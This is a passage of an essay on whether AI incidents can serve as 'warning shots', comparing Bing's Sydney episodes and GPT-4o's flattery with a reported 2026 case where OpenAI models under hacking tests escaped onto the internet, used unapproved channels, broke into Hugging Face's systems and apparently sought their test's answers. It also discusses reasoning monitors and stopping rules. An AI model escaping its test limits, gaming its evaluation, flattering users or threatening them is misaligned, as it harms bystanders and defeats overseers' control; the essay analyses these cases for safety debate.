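Some former OpenAI employees disliked the approach, or at least how the company practised it. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in 2024, told the New York Times that he hadn't signed up to "put things out into the world and see what happens and fix them afterward". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with a much smaller version. This also let the company learn from use, but with much more time between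 steps.

The pace matters because even a quick repair can come after many people have used the product, and audiences have grown more than repair times have shrunk. Bing Chat had about a million testers by late February 2023, while ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. That version reached far more people in three days than Sydney did in ten.

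Public testing also depends on users noticing that something is wrong, so a fault that pleases them or that they can't see may survive it indefinitely. It was easy to notice when a search engine compared a reporter to Hitler, or when a chatbot praised Hitler. The flattering version of GPT-4o was harder to catch because the people in OpenAI's trial liked it. If the flattery had been a little subtler, they might have gone on liking it for months.

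Public testing helps only if someone at the company reads the complaints and can act on them. Microsoft was already testing Sydney on the public in November 2022, and a user found the fault and reported it on the company's website. The representative who answered didn't know what Sydney was, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat eleven weeks later.

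## Can an incident like this work as a warning shot?

Sydney was a poor warning shot, because it taught people little about what AI could do and hardly anyone with power over AI acted on it. A better candidate came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks and called the break-in a "warning shot". By then, people in AI safety had been arguing for nine years about whether any incident could work as a warning shot, and many doubted it.

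### The missing fire alarm

Much of the argument goes back to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Some people thought it was too far off to prepare for and planned to start preparing when it got closer. Yudkowsky believed they were waiting for a signal that would never come.

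Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. He argues that people fear looking foolish, so they check how worried the others seem, while the others are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

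Yudkowsky expected only ambiguous signs of AGI, which somebody can always explain away. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. He took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously, but a critic could say the same about Go. He also doubted that a clear sign would help much. He argued that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number won't become competent after a hundred million of those numbers leak.

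Yudkowsky was writing about signs that AGI is near, and a chatbot's insults have little to do with that. But he also predicted that any general panic would start by coincidence and focus on "relatively trivial dangers". Someone who thinks people overreacted to Sydney could cite that prediction.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, agreed with about half of the essay but disputed the part about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though a real alarm was ringing. Grace thought people usually recognize a danger gradually. For example, one person mentions an odd smell, trying to sound casual, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Concern about the ozone layer seems to have spread this way. A few people worried and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in a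 1976 report, and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible.

Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the siren goes off largely because an official decided long ago that they must. That official wrote the rule at a desk and had no reason to worry about looking scared. Grace half-jokingly suggested that when GPT-7 arrives, sirens should sound in every building until the authorities have checked that it is safe. People who wanted Bing Chat shut down in 2023 had no agreed rule to cite, so they ended up arguing about a petition.

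The reaction to Sydney looked more like Grace's account than like a fire alarm. Some writers were frightened, some of their readers followed, and Marcus turned to policy, but there was no moment when everyone agreed it was time to act. *AI fire alarm scenarios*, a forum post written after Grace's essay, sets a much stricter standard, counting an event as a fire alarm if it makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who had written a popular book on AI alignment, sounded at the time. Nothing suggests that Sydney came close to meeting that standard.

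### Would governments listen?

A fire alarm makes it respectable to act on a danger, but a warning shot must also reveal the danger. In October 2022, four months before Bing Chat, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that COVID had been a practice test and governments had failed it. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, yet governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Only a few scientists wanted to do that research, and much of it ran on public money. Soares expected governments to do even worse with AI, because AI companies stood to make fortunes and the danger was harder to explain.

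Several people thought he was making too much of one case. They pointed out that governments had banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. One of them also recalled a rule from Anders Sandberg, who studies large-scale risks, that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", which is less encouraging because many people want AI.

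*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, another forum post, disputes the comparison with COVID. It argues that nobody could blame COVID on an American laboratory, but that if the press could blame a company like Google for millions of deaths, AI research would almost shut down. That is plausible, but it predicts the response to a catastrophe, and a warning shot is supposed to come before one.

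Another commenter, who noticed that Hubinger had already made much the same point, wrote that a warning shot could work by convincing AI companies that the risk is real and making them more willing to adopt safety measures, even if it didn't move governments. This objection has held up well, because in both 2023 and 2026 the company responsible acted long before any legislature did.

Soares and Yudkowsky later became only slightly more hopeful. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that people might respond half-heartedly even to a fairly clear sign, or in a way that backfires. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was blunter in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). Elmore was tired of allies who hoped that small disasters would win the argument for them. If people can't immediately see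 how AI caused a death, Elmore expects them to be confused, and then to worry less the next time because they have heard it before.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, turns these worries into eight conditions. The event has to happen, and happen early enough for people to respond. It must be visceral, sudden and surprising. It must lead people to blame AI and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready. A pandemic created with AI's help could easily fail to meet these conditions, because investigators might never trace it to AI, and governments might respond by buying more AI for medicine.

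As a warning shot, Sydney was fairly sudden and surprising, and nobody doubted that an AI was responsible. But it did little to turn people against AI, since many wanted more of it, and its critics had no policy ready.

*Bing's threats are a warning shot*, an unsigned essay written within weeks of the episodes, argues that people should treat them as a wake-up call. Its author was most unsettled that Microsoft had connected such a powerful tool to the web without knowing how it would respond. The essay also argues that it is irrelevant whether the chatbot "meant" its threats, and that language models will never again be this weak or this easy to manage. To show how powerful they already were, it cites results on a Google coding interview, business school exams, and a test of guessing what other people believe. But those results came from ChatGPT and its close relatives, so readers had to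 connect them to Bing Chat's bad behavior themselves.

### Why Branwen thinks nobody will recognise one

In August 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY", and Gwern Branwen responded with the argument that became *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*. The argument starts by defining a warning shot as an event in which nothing terrible happens, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. When soldiers at a checkpoint fire on a car and kill the people inside, newspapers don't call it a warning shot. So anyone who uses the term has already concluded that something worse could have happened. A person who doesn't believe in the danger will see the same event as a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising very little, because they will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them of the danger.

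Branwen next argues that early failures will look silly, because a system too weak to do much harm will also be bad at trying. Branwen compares such a system to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh at the threat because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody can promise that about AI. Branwen found a real example in Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher. Ng's five-year-old daughter recruited her three-year-old brother to mislead Ng at hide-and-seek, but she whispered the plan so loudly that Ng heard all of it. Ng concluded that abilities develop slowly and that people would notice a deceptive AI well in advance.

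After an incident like this, the company fixes the bug, and people get used to what remains. Branwen thought Mikhail Parakhin, the Bing manager, had this attitude. Every fix removed a symptom but left the cause in place, while people set Sydney's outbursts to music and turned them into memes. When a Meta model could imitate Sydney in 2024, Branwen imagined that the public would be bored.

Eventually, people start to treat near misses as evidence of safety. They do this with the Cold War, when commanders several times came close to ordering a nuclear attack. Because no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, they conclude that the danger was never very great. Safety researchers call a related habit the normalization of deviance. A fault appears, nothing bad follows, and staff come to accept it as normal, which is why accident reports contain so many old warnings.

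This describes the response to Sydney very well, but the claim about circularity goes too far. It applies only to people who never specify what would worry them. If someone writes down in advance that they will worry when an AI escapes from a test and attacks a stranger's computers, other people can hold them to that.

### Information and action

One reader replied to Branwen that an AI can do serious harm only if it is both badly aligned and capable enough to cause damage. The reader considered bad alignment "old news" by 2024, so the real warning shot would come when a system showed both. Another reader suggested thinking of a warning shot as one that "only fails to be lethal because the guy missed". Sydney's threats, by contrast, were harmless because it had no means of carrying them out.

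Others brought up Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Nobody died, yet the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power, which suggests that a harmless event can change a great deal. A sceptic replied that at least eight nuclear accidents had been more serious and that most of them had provoked a much weaker reaction. On this view, the backlash was a poor guide to the danger, and people decide only afterwards which events were warning shots.

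They were partly arguing about different things. One was whether an incident is evidence of a danger, meaning that it is more likely to happen when the danger is real than when it isn't. The other was whether it leads people to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Three Mile Island clearly did that, whether or not it was good evidence of danger.

How much a company learns from an incident can be a poor guide to whether it acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will pause its training once it puts the chance of serious trouble above 10%, and that it now puts it at 2%. An incident that is four times as likely if the danger is real raises its estimate to about 8%, so the company carries on. If a more worried company starts at 9%, an incident only 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real raises its estimate to about 11%, and it pauses. The second company acts despite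 learning far less because it was already close to its threshold, so the effect of an incident depends heavily on what people believed beforehand.

### Sydney and the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet, communicated through unapproved channels, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. KQED reports they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to attack another company. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its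 models.

The break-in was far more informative than Sydney because it combined forbidden behaviour with real skill. Sydney had shown almost nothing about what a model could do if it tried. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Bloomberg that the models had done in hours what would take a human hacker weeks.

The incident is also a poor guide to what a model would do on an ordinary task such as booking flights, because the models were assigned to hack and their safeguards had been weakened. They did not seem to hate anyone, either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. But that motive is closer than Sydney's behavior was to the danger Holden Karnofsky had described in 2023, in which developers reward an AI for whatever gets results.

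People still drew different conclusions from the same facts, as Branwen would expect. Sam Altman first called the break-in "a significant security incident", according to DW. Axios was writing about a warning shot a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but the experts it quoted were mainly worried about criminals getting similar models. OpenAI adopted the term on 26 August and applied it to the loss of human control over AI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office presented the break-in as one company's failure to test its technology responsibly.

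The consequences were also much larger than in 2023:

| | Sydney, February 2023 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Upset users | A break-in at another company |
| The company's description | Replies outside its "designed tone" | A "warning shot" |
| Main restriction | Five turns per chat | A pause in some training |
| Explanation | Short blog posts | A technical report, and a separate outside investigation |
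| Official response | A senator's letter and a few questions at hearings | Demands from 15 states, and a lawsuit from California |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a fire alarm of the kind Grace described, because someone else has already decided when to stop, and the engineer on duty doesn't need the courage to look frightened.

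OpenAI did all this partly because of outside pressure, not purely because it had learned something. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes demands from the rest of the industry and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodging reporters' questions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports new calls for restrictions on AI. Altman spent part of the following week in Washington pushing for the quick release of his company's latest model. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

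The effect on the public is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of attention to AI risk in September, but a researcher, Jacob Coxon, also resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about human extinction. The break-in probably made people more receptive to his warning, though nobody has separated the effects of the two events.

Warning signs also preceded the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their tests. One team had already noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The company admitted that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. This is what Branwen expects an accident report to contain, and it resembles what happened to Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney.

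### Capability or a prepared audience?

The agents of 2026 could do real damage, and people were much more willing to believe in the danger than they had been in 2023. It would be impossible to tell from these two incidents alone which difference mattered more, but two failures from 2025 help a little.

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the public had already seen Sydney, the pause letter and the extinction statement. That preparation wasn't enough to make the incident work as a warning shot. The chatbot could do little except post, and people were using a newer version of it within the month.

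*Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic disrupted later that year, in which its coding agent had done most of the work by itself. The capability was real this time, but people had directed the attack. Anthropic argued for continuing to develop such models because the abilities that help attackers also make the models "crucial for cyber defense".

Of these cases, only the Hugging Face break-in combined serious capability with behaviour nobody had asked for, and it led to the strongest response. That supports the reader who told Branwen that a warning shot needs both. The evidence is weak, though, because the cases involve different companies and OpenAI also had to deal with an angry victim and state attorneys general.

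Preparation seems to have mattered more the second time OpenAI found unauthorised internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company reported that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Staff had also seen unauthorised access in late May, but testing had continued. By September, the company knew what such access could lead to and had written rules for stopping.
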